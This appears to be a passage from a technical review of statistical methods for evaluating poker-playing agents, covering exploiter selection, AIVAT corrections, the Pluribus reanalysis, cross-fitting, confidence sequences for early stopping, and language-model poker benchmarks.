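The last two exploiters have each played 21,250 hands, compared with 5,000 if the hands had been split equally among all 20. With AIVAT, the extra hands reduce each finalist's standard error from 57 to 28 mbb/h, which makes it easier to choose between them.

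A strong exploiter may have bad luck in the first round. If its true average is 187 mbb/h above the middle of the group, it has about a 5% chance of finishing in the bottom half after 1,250 hands with AIVAT. Dropping it would leave the evaluator with a weaker exploiter, but the final bound would still be valid.

The evaluator should leave the survivors' earlier hands out of the final average, because survivors tend to have been lucky in them. Andrews and colleagues note that medical statisticians have methods for a similar problem in trials that drop treatments along the way. These methods recover some of the information in the early data but require more complicated calculations. The evaluator should also fix the length of each round beforehand, since stopping the final test when the result looks good would require the methods described in a later section.

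### Splitting a fixed number of hands

Suppose an evaluator can afford 200,000 hands, the same total as 20 exploiters with 10,000 each. More screening hands lead to a better choice of exploiter, and more final hands give a narrower margin. To see the trade-off, assume that the exploiters' true averages have a standard deviation of 100 mbb/h, that all 20 play the same number of screening hands, and that AIVAT gives a standard deviation of 4.05 big blinds per hand. On average, the chosen exploiter's true advantage over the group mean is

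1.87 × 100² / √(100² + screening standard error²)

and the final test's margin is 1.645 × 4,050 / √(final hands). Subtracting the margin from the advantage gives the expected lower bound, measured from the group mean.

| Screening hands | Final hands | True advantage of the chosen exploiter (mbb/h) | Final margin (mbb/h) | Expected lower bound above the group mean (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 180,000 | 115 | 16 | 99 |
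| 50,000 | 150,000 | 145 | 17 | 128 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 162 | 21 | 141 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 169 | 30 | 139 |
| 180,000 | 20,000 | 172 | 47 | 125 |

In this example, splitting the hands evenly between screening and the final test is close to the best choice, and using anything from half to three quarters of them for screening gives nearly the same bound. Using all 200,000 hands for screening with the Bonferroni correction gives an expected bound of only 88. The ordinary, invalid bound from the same hands averages 135, which is still lower than the valid bound from the even split. The even split does better because its final test gives 100,000 hands to one exploiter, which makes the margin much smaller than after 10,000 hands.

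When winnings are measured by chips alone, an even split gives an expected bound only 22 mbb/h above the group mean, and the Bonferroni correction gives an expected bound 58 mbb/h below the mean. The best split depends on how much the exploiters differ. If they were all equally good, screening would waste hands, and the evaluator should pick one exploiter at random and give it all the hands.

### What to report

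A reader needs to know how many candidates the evaluator tried, counting training runs, checkpoints, bet settings and any exploiters left out of the paper. Omitted exploiters matter because a research group may publish only those that beat some threshold. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) treats this kind of selection as a version of the file-drawer problem, in which unfavourable results go unpublished and the published ones look better than they should.

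The evaluator should also state the selection rule, when it was fixed, and whether the final games were new. If they were not, a reader can use the number of candidates to apply the Bonferroni correction, provided the paper gives a standard error.

If a report gives the results of all the training runs, or at least their standard deviation, readers can judge how much of the winner's lead could be luck. If 20 exploiters' results have a standard deviation of 108 mbb/h and each result has a standard error of 40, the exploiters' true averages have a standard deviation of about √(108² − 40²) ≈ 100. If the standard error were also 108, the results would be no evidence that any exploiter was better than another.

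A complete report can be short, as in this example: "We trained 20 exploiters from different random seeds and kept the last checkpoint of each. Each played 5,000 screening hands, and we chose the one with the highest AIVAT average, a rule we had fixed beforehand. The 20 averages had a standard deviation of 115 mbb/h. The chosen exploiter then played 100,000 new hands, and we computed our lower bound from those hands alone."

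## The Pluribus hands: how choosing the correction afterwards can produce any result

A report on an exploiter should also state when the evaluator chose the value function used for the corrections. MIVAT and AIVAT keep the average unbiased only if that choice comes before the evaluated hands. Kim and Sandholm used the published hands of Pluribus, the program for six-player no-limit hold'em, to show how misleading a later choice can be.

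### One set of hands, two signs

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals over 12 days in 2019. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe a pool of 13 players who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Five of them at a time played against one copy of the program. All six started each hand with 100 big blinds, and Pluribus did not adapt its strategy to its opponents.

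The match is useful here because the same hands produced two estimates with opposite signs. Because there were six players at the table, the program's average winnings don't bound any player's exploitability in the two-player sense.

| Estimate | Win rate (mbb/h) | Standard error | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | −70 | 88 | −242 to 102 | −215 |
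| AIVAT | 48 | 25 | −1 to 97 | 7 |

The chip results don't show whether Pluribus was a winning or a losing player. If its true edge was 48 mbb/h, it had about a 29% chance of being behind after 10,000 hands. Reducing the standard error to 25 mbb/h without AIVAT would have taken about 124,000 hands, or roughly five months at the pace of the experiment.

The AIVAT result supports only the narrow claim that Pluribus won on average against this group of professionals. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test; a two-tailed test would have given about 0.056. The estimate exceeds the one-tailed threshold by only 7 mbb/h, so even a small bias in the correction could have changed whether the result was significant. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that the program won money against the five humans, but it finished about 700 big blinds behind in chips.

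Including a few more hands could also have changed the conclusion. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) mentions 13 extra hands that the professionals played beyond the planned 10,000. Keeping to the planned number was the right decision, but it lowered the program's estimated win rate from 50.9 to 47.7 mbb/h. With the extra hands, even the two-sided interval would have been just above zero, assuming a standard error of 25.

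### How an unbiased correction changes the sign

A correction with a long-run average of zero can still be far from zero in one match. By AIVAT's estimate, bad luck with the cards and with Pluribus's own random choices cost it 118 mbb/h, or 1,180 big blinds in total.

A few large pots can account for much of that. If Pluribus goes all-in with aces against kings before any public cards appear and loses, the corrections for those cards add about 160 big blinds. The whole difference would be explained if Pluribus had seven or eight more hands like this than hands with the roles reversed, where it wins with kings against aces.

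The two estimates are compatible. If the error left in the AIVAT estimate is unrelated to the correction, the average correction has a standard error of about √(88² − 25²) ≈ 84 mbb/h. The gap of 118 mbb/h between the estimates is then 1.4 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

### Every player wins, and every player loses

Kim and Sandholm, who could correct only for the cards, took the 10,000 hands as given and looked for a value function that would make the results look as precise as possible. For a finished hand, the corrected result has the form

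corrected result = fixed part + Σ coefficient × value

where the sum runs over the positions that enter the correction, including those that other cards would have produced. The known probabilities determine the coefficients. Kim and Sandholm let an optimiser adjust the value of every such position separately, in whatever way reduced the variance of the corrected results.

After 250 rounds of adjustment, all 14 players appeared to be winning by more than 2,000 mbb/h, with estimates from 2,006 to 2,064. They can't all have been winning, because every chip one player wins comes from another. Six players winning at that rate would together gain more than 12 big blinds per hand, with no one losing them.

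The estimate for Pluribus was 2,062 with a standard error of 25, the same standard error as in the original AIVAT analysis, so someone who saw only the line for Pluribus might not notice anything wrong with the precision.

In a second experiment, Kim and Sandholm optimised the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error. They fitted two value functions for each player, one to make the player look like a winner and one to make the same player look like a loser. Both attempts succeeded for every player. Pluribus had a t-statistic of 93 with the first function and −95 with the second, when 1.645 is enough for significance in a one-sided test. All 28 results were more than 19 standard errors from zero.

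A single deal shows how this is possible. Once the twelve private cards are known, the three public cards can be any of 9,880 sets. Suppose the evaluator waits to see which set is dealt, then gives that set a value of −2 big blinds for some player and every other set a value of zero. The expected value before the deal is −2/9,880, so the correction adds almost 2 big blinds to the player's result.

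If the evaluator had chosen those values before the deal, the player would have gained 2 big blinds once in 9,880 deals and lost 0.0002 in each of the rest, for an average of zero. But by choosing afterwards, the evaluator can add 2 big blinds every time. The same position hardly ever comes up twice in 10,000 hands, so nearly every hand has a new value to adjust. In hands that end before any public cards are dealt, the evaluator can do the same with the deal of the private cards.

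The evaluator can remove the variance in the same way. If a player's actual result is X, assigning the value X − 2 to the cards that came makes the corrected result almost exactly 2 big blinds. Doing this for every hand gives a win rate of 2,000 mbb/h with a standard error close to zero.

### What the proof assumes

Burch and colleagues' proof that AIVAT is unbiased uses the same value function for every card that could have come. An evaluator who fits the values afterwards uses one function if a king comes and another if a queen comes, so the corrections no longer have to cancel.

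Each value function gives an unbiased estimate, but choosing the one that gives the most favourable result biases the reported estimate, just as reporting the best of several exploiters does.

The damage depends on how many weights the evaluator can adjust. A linear formula with 30 weights, fitted by least squares to the same 10,000 hands it corrects, typically understates the variance by only about 0.3%, because each weight removes roughly one hand's share of the variance. A formula with at least as many weights as hands can often fit every result exactly, leaving no variance. A large neural network trained on the evaluation hands may come close to such an exact fit.

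Kim and Sandholm say that the original Pluribus results were correct and that they know of no published AIVAT analysis that breaks the rule. Sandholm co-wrote both papers, so this assurance is not independent. But the new experiments don't count against the 2019 estimate, because they used a different value function fitted in a different way.

### Fixing the values first, or scoring other hands

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the value function before the first evaluated hand. Others can verify this if the evaluator publishes the file, or a digital fingerprint of it, before the match.

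If hands are too expensive to set some aside for training, cross-fitting lets the evaluator use all of them for both purposes. Kim and Sandholm used it in the second part of their paper:

1. Divide the 10,000 hands into ten groups of 1,000.
2. Fit a value function on nine groups.
3. Use it to correct the hands in the tenth.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then average all the corrected results.

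When a function scores a hand, it has learned nothing from that hand, so the correction still averages zero. The usual standard error is only approximate, because hands in different groups help train each other's value functions. The effect is normally small if removing a few hands hardly changes the fitted values. (Learning only from earlier hands, as Li and colleagues do, is another valid arrangement.)

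Both playings of a duplicate deal must go into the same group, or the function could learn from one playing which cards will come in the other. The evaluator must also choose the features and training settings without looking at the final scores. Trying 20 versions of the whole procedure and keeping the one with the best result would again mean choosing the correction by its result.

With cross-fitting, an overfitted value function reduces precision instead of producing false significance. The method that produced impossible win rates used the same hands for training and scoring. When Kim and Sandholm used separate hands for each, their weakest value function gave a standard error of 99 mbb/h, larger than with no correction.

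A reader can also compare the corrected average with the uncorrected one. The difference is the average correction, which should be within about two standard errors of zero. For Pluribus in the variance experiment, the difference is 2,062 − (−70) = 2,132 mbb/h. Its standard error cannot exceed the sum of the two averages' standard errors, 88 + 25 = 113, so the correction is at least 18 standard errors above zero. This check catches only gross errors. If the standard error were 84, as in the original analysis, a correction that was wrong by 160 mbb/h would pass.

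### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Kim and Sandholm's second result concerns value functions that are reliable in some positions and poor in others. They used a learning method called Gaussian process regression, which gives an uncertainty along with each value. If the errors in the values are unrelated, the uncertainty of one hand's corrected result is

Var(corrected result) = Σ coefficient² × Var(value)

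The main experiment also allowed for related errors. Kim and Sandholm used inverse-variance weighting, giving each hand a weight of 1/Var so that hands with more reliable values counted for more.

| Method | Win rate of Pluribus (mbb/h) | Standard error | Estimated bias from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | −70 | 88 | – |
| Linear value function | −98 | 85 | – |
| Gaussian process, equal weights | −25 | 99 | – |
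| Gaussian process, weighted | −22 | 75 | 3 |
| Bayesian linear regression, equal weights | −80 | 83 | – |
| Bayesian linear regression, weighted | 0 | 74 | 80 |
| Original AIVAT analysis | 48 | 25 | – |

Weighting cut the Gaussian process's standard error from 99 to 75, so it needs about 43% fewer hands for the same precision. But the unweighted 99 was worse than the 88 from using the chips alone, probably because the method learned from only 1,000 hands in each round of cross-fitting. With weighting, the Gaussian process needs about 27% fewer hands than the chips alone and 22% fewer than the linear value function.

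Only the original analysis had Pluribus's action probabilities. The other methods therefore could not remove the noise from its random choices or average over the private hands it might have held. Even the weighted estimates would need about nine times as many hands to match the original analysis's standard error of 25.

The human players posed the same problem in 2019 because nobody knew their action probabilities. Brown and Sandholm adjusted the players' results only for the private cards. The professional who played the most hands (9,121) won 142 mbb/h with a standard error of 86. Taken alone, this result would just pass a one-sided 5% test, but it is the strongest among 13 players and is far from significant after a Bonferroni correction.

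### When the weights bias the average

Weighting can favour some kinds of hands over others. For a large number of hands, Kim and Sandholm give the resulting bias as

bias = Cov(weight, corrected result) / average weight

Suppose an exploiter loses 0.2 big blinds on average in the 90% of hands with small pots and wins 2.3 in the other 10%. Its true average is 50 mbb/h. If the values are less certain in big pots and those hands get a quarter of the weight, the weighted average is

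(0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.25 × 2.3) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25) ≈ −0.132 big blinds

so the exploiter appears to lose 132 mbb/h. If the signs were reversed, a losing exploiter would appear to win by the same amount, and playing more hands would not remove the error.

Kim and Sandholm argue that their weights should cause no bias, because the uncertainty in these statistical models depends on the position, not the observed results. But the position also affects how much a player wins, as the example shows, so the weights and the results can be related. The estimated bias was 3 mbb/h for the Gaussian process but 80 for the Bayesian regressions, as large as the whole shift from −80 to 0. If the estimate of 80 is right, the weighted figure has a typical total error of √(74² + 80²) ≈ 109 mbb/h, compared with 83 for equal weights.

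They also doubt that a player could manipulate the weights, since it would have to predict where the evaluator's value function is uncertain. But an exploiter may influence the weights by accident, because the unusual positions in which it wins are often the ones with the least certain values. The hands that reveal the weakness would then count less.

An evaluator can use the uncertainty without this risk by shrinking or skipping individual corrections where the values are unreliable. The average stays unbiased as long as the evaluator makes each of these decisions before seeing the card or action in question and gives every hand the same weight.

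### Training both the exploiter and the value function

A researcher who trains an exploiter usually trains the value function too, and so controls both the player and the scoring. The researcher can use the same preliminary hands to choose the exploiter and fit the value function, provided they then freeze both and play new hands for the final estimate.

If the final test gives a wider interval than the researcher hoped, they may be tempted to refit the value function to the test hands and score them again. This would probably narrow the interval, but the new lower bound would no longer have its stated 95% confidence. It could even make an unexploitable victim appear to have a large and certain weakness. The researcher can instead retrain on the test hands and then play a new set, or use cross-fitting if the plan specified it from the start.

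Choosing among ready-made value functions can also mislead. The equal-weight estimates for Pluribus that corrected only for the cards ranged from −98 to −25 mbb/h on the same hands, although none of the functions had been fitted to those hands. A researcher who calculated all of them and reported only the highest would gain more than the edge that professionals consider sizable. The final report should therefore name one value function chosen in advance and give the uncorrected average beside the corrected one.

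In some evaluations, the people who build an agent do not also choose the values used to score it. *PokerSkill*, for example, takes its AIVAT scores for language-model agents from GTO Wizard's own implementation. GTO Wizard also supplies the uncorrected result of each hand, so others can check the average correction.

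## AV-AIVAT: stopping an evaluation early without false claims

An evaluator who fixes the exploiter and the value function in advance still has to decide when to stop playing. Li and colleagues simulated an evaluator who watches an ordinary 95% interval and stops as soon as it excludes zero. They took 71,439 AIVAT results from real hold'em hands and shifted each player's results to average zero. They then simulated 2,000 matches, each with up to 5,000 results drawn at random from this pool, in which the evaluator checked the interval after every hand from the 30th onward.

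No player had an edge in these matches, but 1,227 of the matches (61%) ended with a claim that someone did. Half of those claims came within the first 59 hands.

A valid 95% interval, checked once, is wrong 5% of the time. Each further check adds another chance that the average will be past the threshold by luck, and the evaluator stops as soon as it is. The share of false claims was 51% in matches of 1,000 hands and 58% in matches of 2,500. In a match with no end, an ordinary interval is certain to exclude the true average eventually.

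Rare large values in poker results probably add to the false claims caused by repeated looking. They make an interval from 30 hands unreliable even for someone who looks only once. By hand 59, about 31% of the matches had already produced a false claim, whereas fewer than 20% would have done so if the results were normally distributed.

The simulation counts claims in either direction. An evaluator who stopped only when an exploiter seemed to be winning would make false claims less often, but still at least 30% of the time if lucky and unlucky runs were equally common.

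### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true average μ with 95% probability at one number of hands, chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each hand, with a stronger guarantee:

P(μ lies in the interval after hand t, for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate, such as 5%. In at least 95% of matches, the interval is never wrong at any point, so no stopping rule can pick out a moment when it is. The evaluator may also continue after a disappointing result.

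A gambling argument shows how such a guarantee is possible. Rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be a proposed value for their true average. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a stake λ before each hand. If the rescaled result is Z, the hand multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Z − m)

If m is the true average, this factor averages 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler who starts with 1 unit, makes fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. If the chance were higher, stopping at 40 would leave the gambler with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

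A second gambler bets that the results will be lower than m. The evaluator rules out m as soon as either gambler reaches 40 units. The interval consists of the values not yet ruled out. The chance of ever ruling out the true average is at most 2/40, or 5%, however long the match lasts.

### The exact version and its minimum width

Li and colleagues use two kinds of confidence sequence. The empirical-Bernstein version is exact, meaning that its guarantee holds for any number of hands. It requires a bound B such that every result lies between −B and B. After t hands,

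half-width = 2B × [log(2/α) + Σ v × ψ(λ)] / Σ λ

where the sums run over the hands so far and log is the natural logarithm. For each hand, v is four times the squared distance between the rescaled result and an estimate of the average from earlier hands, and ψ(λ) = (−log(1 − λ) − λ)/4. The evaluator chooses each λ between 0 and 1/2 before seeing the hand.

The terms v × ψ(λ) are never negative, and Σ λ is at most t/2. The half-width therefore cannot be smaller than

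2B × log(2/α) / (t/2) = 4B log(2/α) / t

At α = 5%, log(2/α) is about 3.69. With stacks of 200 big blinds, B is 200 for uncorrected winnings, and the minimum half-width is about 2,951/t big blinds. The interval cannot shrink to ±1 big blind until hand 2,952, or to ±50 mbb/h until about hand 59,000.

This minimum does not depend on the variance, so AIVAT cannot lower it. AIVAT can raise it, because a corrected result may be larger than the most chips a player could win.

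### The asymptotic version

The other version needs no bound. Its half-width after t hands is

s × √[ 2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × log(√(tρ² + 1)/α) ]

where s is the standard deviation of the results so far, and ρ is a constant that determines at what length of match the interval is most efficient. Li and colleagues set ρ for about 1,000 hands. At that point, the interval is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many hands.

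This version is asymptotic, meaning its guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of hands grows. Like an ordinary interval, it is often too narrow early in a match, before any rare large results have appeared.

Li and colleagues recalculated the exact and asymptotic intervals at the moments when the ordinary interval had produced its 1,227 false claims. The exact interval contained zero every time, and the asymptotic interval did in all but one case. But when they used the asymptotic version to monitor all 5,000 hands, it produced false claims in 208 of the 2,000 matches (10.4%), about twice the stated 5%.

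The exact formula produced no false claims, but this was not a fair test of its guarantee because Li and colleagues set B from the largest result in each simulated match, including hands played after the stopping point.

With a true edge of 100 mbb/h added to the results, the asymptotic version detected it in 81% of matches, after a median of 960 hands. It always detected an edge of 200 mbb/h, after a median of 173 hands. The ordinary interval usually led to a claim much earlier, but most of those claims were premature even though the edge was real. The asymptotic version would have confirmed only 1.4% of the early claims at 100 mbb/h and 7% at 200 mbb/h.

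### A value function that keeps learning

AV-AIVAT, short for anytime-valid AIVAT, applies these sequences to AIVAT results. It also lets the value function improve during the evaluation by using earlier hands, as long as the values used for a hand don't depend on that hand.

The evaluator still fixes the value function before each hand, so the correction averages zero whatever happened in earlier hands, and the corrected result has the true average μ. Training the value function on a hand before using it to score that hand would remove this guarantee, as the impossible win rates in the Pluribus experiment showed.

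When the value function learns during the evaluation, early hands affect how later ones are scored, so the corrected results are no longer independent. But each result's error still has mean zero given all the earlier hands, so the errors are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is still the sum of their variances.

Li and colleagues measured the benefit in Leduc hold'em with 100 simulated matches of 8,192 hands. The frozen value function assumed that the opponent acted at random. The learning value function updated its model of the opponent each time the number of hands doubled.

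| Value function | SD per hand (chips) | Median hands to reach ±0.2 chips | Median hands to reach ±0.1 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 3,760 | not reached |
| Frozen | 1.80 | 754 | 3,078 |
| Learning from past hands | 1.49 | 649 | 2,280 |
| Exact values | 1.40 | 473 | 1,786 |

Learning removed most of the excess variance caused by the wrong opponent model. At ±0.1 chips, it reduced the number of hands needed by about a quarter, but it still required more hands than exact values did because the corrections were poor in the early hands.

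### A test with a known true value

Li and colleagues also calculated a player's true average in Leduc hold'em, so they could check how often each interval was wrong. They matched a well-trained player against a briefly trained one. The first player's true average was −0.0048 chips per hand. In 400 matches of 4,000 hands, AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of 8.

The asymptotic version excluded the true average at some point in 3.75% of matches without AIVAT and 2.25% with it. The exact version did so in 0.5% of matches without AIVAT and 0% with it. Both versions stayed below the stated 5%, so the asymptotic version's 10.4% rate in hold'em probably comes from the more extreme results in that game.

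The exact version required a bound on the corrected results. No player can win or lose more than 13 chips in a hand of Leduc, and the value function stays within the same limits. Most of the values in the corrections cancel over a hand, because the value after one event is also the value before the next. They don't cancel at the opponent's decisions, which AIVAT does not correct when it doesn't know the opponent's strategy. The opponent makes at most four decisions in a hand, and each can move the corrected result by up to 26 chips, so the bound is 13 + 4 × 26 = 117 chips.

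Because of this larger bound, AIVAT increases the number of hands needed for moderate precision. With B = 117, the exact interval cannot reach ±0.5 chips before hand 3,453. Without AIVAT, B is 13, and the same formula reaches ±0.5 after roughly 700 hands. The measured interval with AIVAT was ±0.435 chips after 4,000 hands, within 1% of the minimum possible at that point. AIVAT would start to help the exact interval only at a half-width of very roughly 0.1 chips.

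### The benchmark that supplied the hold'em hands

The 71,439 hands come from 15 configurations of language-model agents playing through an online service described in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). Each agent plays two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. GTO Wizard AI approximates an equilibrium and beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands.

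Provost and colleagues tested 14 language models for 5,000 hands each, at a total cost of about $5,200. The best of these early-2026 models, GPT-5.3 with its highest reasoning setting, lost an AIVAT-estimated 160 mbb/h, while GPT-4 lost 1,362. Luck often hid the difference in skill. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 won 209 mbb/h in chips, but its AIVAT estimate was a loss of 204.

In their main results table, the margins for the five GPT-5 models are one standard error, while the others are 95% margins, about twice as large, as a comparison with the detailed results shows. The table lists margins of 30 mbb/h for GPT-5.3 and 86 for Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.3's 95% margin is 60. The gap of 43 mbb/h between the two models is less than one standard error.

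*PokerSkill* used the same service to test whether expert advice helps language models play. Its software describes the situation in words, looks up rules written by experienced players and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions. GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/h with this help and 132 ± 25 without it. The rules without a language model lost 132 ± 19.

The results table labels these margins as one standard error, while an appendix describes the paper's intervals as 95%. The table is probably right, because the benchmark figures it includes are standard errors. If so, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 with expert advice runs from −98 to −16.

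*PokerSkill* also reports that each run lasted "at least 5,000 hands" but doesn't explain why each stopped when it did. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the results did not influence when the run stopped.

### Whose strategy is known

*AV-AIVAT* treats the evaluated agent as the known player in its general formulas, but in the hold'em data the known player is GTO Wizard AI. Provost and colleagues list an "action correction" for the luck in GTO Wizard AI's choices and a second figure that averages over all the private hands it could have held. Neither requires the language model's action probabilities.

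The three papers give different figures for how much this helps:

| Source | Stated reduction in variance or hands | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Provost and colleagues | 10 times | Ordinary play |
| *PokerSkill* | about 30 times | "raw duplicate outcomes" |
| Li and colleagues | 54 times (median of 15 runs) | Chips won in the same hands |

None of the papers explains the differences. The first figure matches what Burch and colleagues measured in 2018 using a much weaker program's values, so it may be a general figure for AIVAT rather than one measured on this service. If *PokerSkill* did compare AIVAT with duplicate results, its figure should be lower, since duplicate dealing already removes some luck. The agents also differ, and the reduction varied widely between runs. The figure of 54 is the best supported because Li and colleagues calculated it from paired results for every hand.

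The benchmark also gives a lower bound on each language model's exploitability, with GTO Wizard AI as the exploiter. For GPT-5.3, the one-sided 95% bound is 160 − 1.645 × 30 ≈ 110 mbb/h. The true value may be much higher because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark misses weaknesses such as bluffing too often, when the bluff loses nothing against an equilibrium player. GTO Wizard AI won only 646 mbb/h from an agent that always folds, 104 less than a best response would, because it sometimes folded its own small blind first.

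### What 74 times fewer hands means

In *AV-AIVAT*, Li and colleagues shuffled the hands of each run 200 times and recorded when the confidence sequence first reached a half-width of 1 big blind. With the asymptotic version, uncorrected winnings took a median of 74 times as many hands as AIVAT results, which matches the reduction claimed in the paper's title. With the exact formula, they took only 1.37 times as many.

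The figure of 1.37 is descriptive, because nobody has proved a bound for the corrected results in hold'em. Li and colleagues used B = 200 for both sets of results. The largest corrected result they observed was 154 big blinds, but a future one could exceed 200.

The saving is small because the minimum width prevents either set of results from reaching ±1 big blind before hand 2,952. It should be larger at finer precision. Li and colleagues suggest a rough guide to the saving when both sets share the same bound:

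variance of uncorrected results / (B × half-width)

with the answer kept between 1 and the reduction in variance. If uncorrected winnings have an SD of 15 big blinds, this gives about 1.1 at ±1 big blind and about 22 at ±50 mbb/h.

The figure of 74 has a different problem, which is that a half-width of 1 big blind is too wide for comparing two reasonable players, though it is enough to identify a disastrous one. It equals 1,000 mbb/h, more than the 750 that an always-folding player loses to a best response. Eleven of the 14 language models in the benchmark lost less than 1,000.

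The corrected results probably reached this target at or just after the first permitted look, at hand 30. Even at ±0.5 big blinds, they reached the target after a median of only 56.5 hands. If Li and colleagues had started looking at hand 60, the ratio of 74 would have been about half as large.

The early stops also rely on standard deviations (SDs) that are too small. The asymptotic formula gives ±0.5 big blinds at hand 56 only if the SD is about 0.75 big blinds. But 237 of the uncorrected results were wins or losses of 200 big blinds, and these alone imply an overall SD of at least 11.5. Dividing by the square root of 54 gives at least about 1.6 for the corrected results, twice what the early hands suggested.

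Rare large results may also explain why the asymptotic version made more false claims with AIVAT than without it. In simulations based on each run separately, the rate of false claims averaged 12.4% for corrected results and about 1.8% for uncorrected ones. AIVAT makes most results very small, so the few large ones are more extreme relative to the rest. The largest corrected result was dozens of standard deviations from the average, while no uncorrected result can be much more than 17 standard deviations away.

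Narrowing an ordinary interval 20-fold, from ±1 big blind to ±50 mbb/h, takes 400 times as many hands. With an SD of 2 big blinds, which is typical of the benchmark's stronger models, an ordinary interval would need about 6,100 hands to reach ±50 mbb/h, and the asymptotic sequence about 17,000 with the settings that Li and colleagues used. At *PokerSkill*'s costs of 7 to 30 cents per hand, 17,000 hands would cost roughly $1,200 to $5,200 for each agent. AIVAT still greatly reduces the number of hands needed, but a useful evaluation takes thousands.

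### Monitoring an exploiter

The evaluator should freeze the exploiter and the victim before the first scored hand, because a confidence sequence estimates one constant average and a learning exploiter's average winnings change. A retrained exploiter counts as another candidate and needs to be scored on new hands.

The value function can keep learning after the exploiter is frozen. If one neural network both chooses the exploiter's moves and supplies the values, the evaluator needs a fixed copy for choosing moves and a separate copy for supplying values. The second copy may learn from each hand after that hand ends.

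Alternating seats also violates the assumption of a constant average, because the exploiter can expect to win more in one seat than in the other. The evaluator can fix this by treating each pair of consecutive hands, one from each seat, as a single result, as with duplicate deals. The evaluator should then check the results only after complete pairs.

Only the lower end of the interval matters for exploitability. In the gambling argument, a lower bound needs only one gambler, who has to reach 20 units instead of 40. This replaces log(2/α) = 3.69 with log(1/α) = 3.00, which lowers the minimum width by 19%.

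The evaluator may stop as soon as the lower bound passes zero or any other value, and may report the highest lower bound seen so far, because all the bounds hold simultaneously. The average at the stopping point tends to be too high, even though the bound is valid, because a rule that stops when results look good is likely to stop during a lucky run.

The choice between the two versions depends on the size of the exploiter's edge. Local best response won 3,302 mbb/h from Act1, with an SD of about 20 big blinds per hand. The exact version would typically need only about 1,000 hands to show that such an exploiter wins. It could do this without AIVAT, so the bound of 200 would not be in doubt. Measuring an edge to within ±50 mbb/h this way would take about 1.7 million hands at an SD of 24 big blinds. For small edges in hold'em, only the asymptotic version with AIVAT is practical.

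Its intervals are too unreliable to use as early as hand 30. An evaluator can take preliminary hands between the same two players, shift their results to average zero, and run the monitor on thousands of matches simulated from them. If more than 5% of these matches produce a false claim, the evaluator can start looking later or use a stricter error rate, and fix these settings before the real test. In Leduc, Li and colleagues chose their settings on 400 simulated matches and tested them on another 400. The intervals excluded the true average in at most 2% of the new matches.

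The exact version suits Go particularly well because a game can only be won or lost. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, B is 1 and the minimum half-width is 14.8/t. When the score is nearly even, an interval of ±5 percentage points for the win rate requires about 840 games, compared with 384 for an ordinary interval with a fixed number of games.

Other researchers can check an early stop if the evaluator publishes the corrected results in order up to the last hand. Li and colleagues recommend also reporting the stopping rule, the first permitted look, the error rate, the constants in the formula and, for the exact version, the reason for the bound. They also recommend recording when the value function changed, so that others can verify that no hand influenced its own correction.
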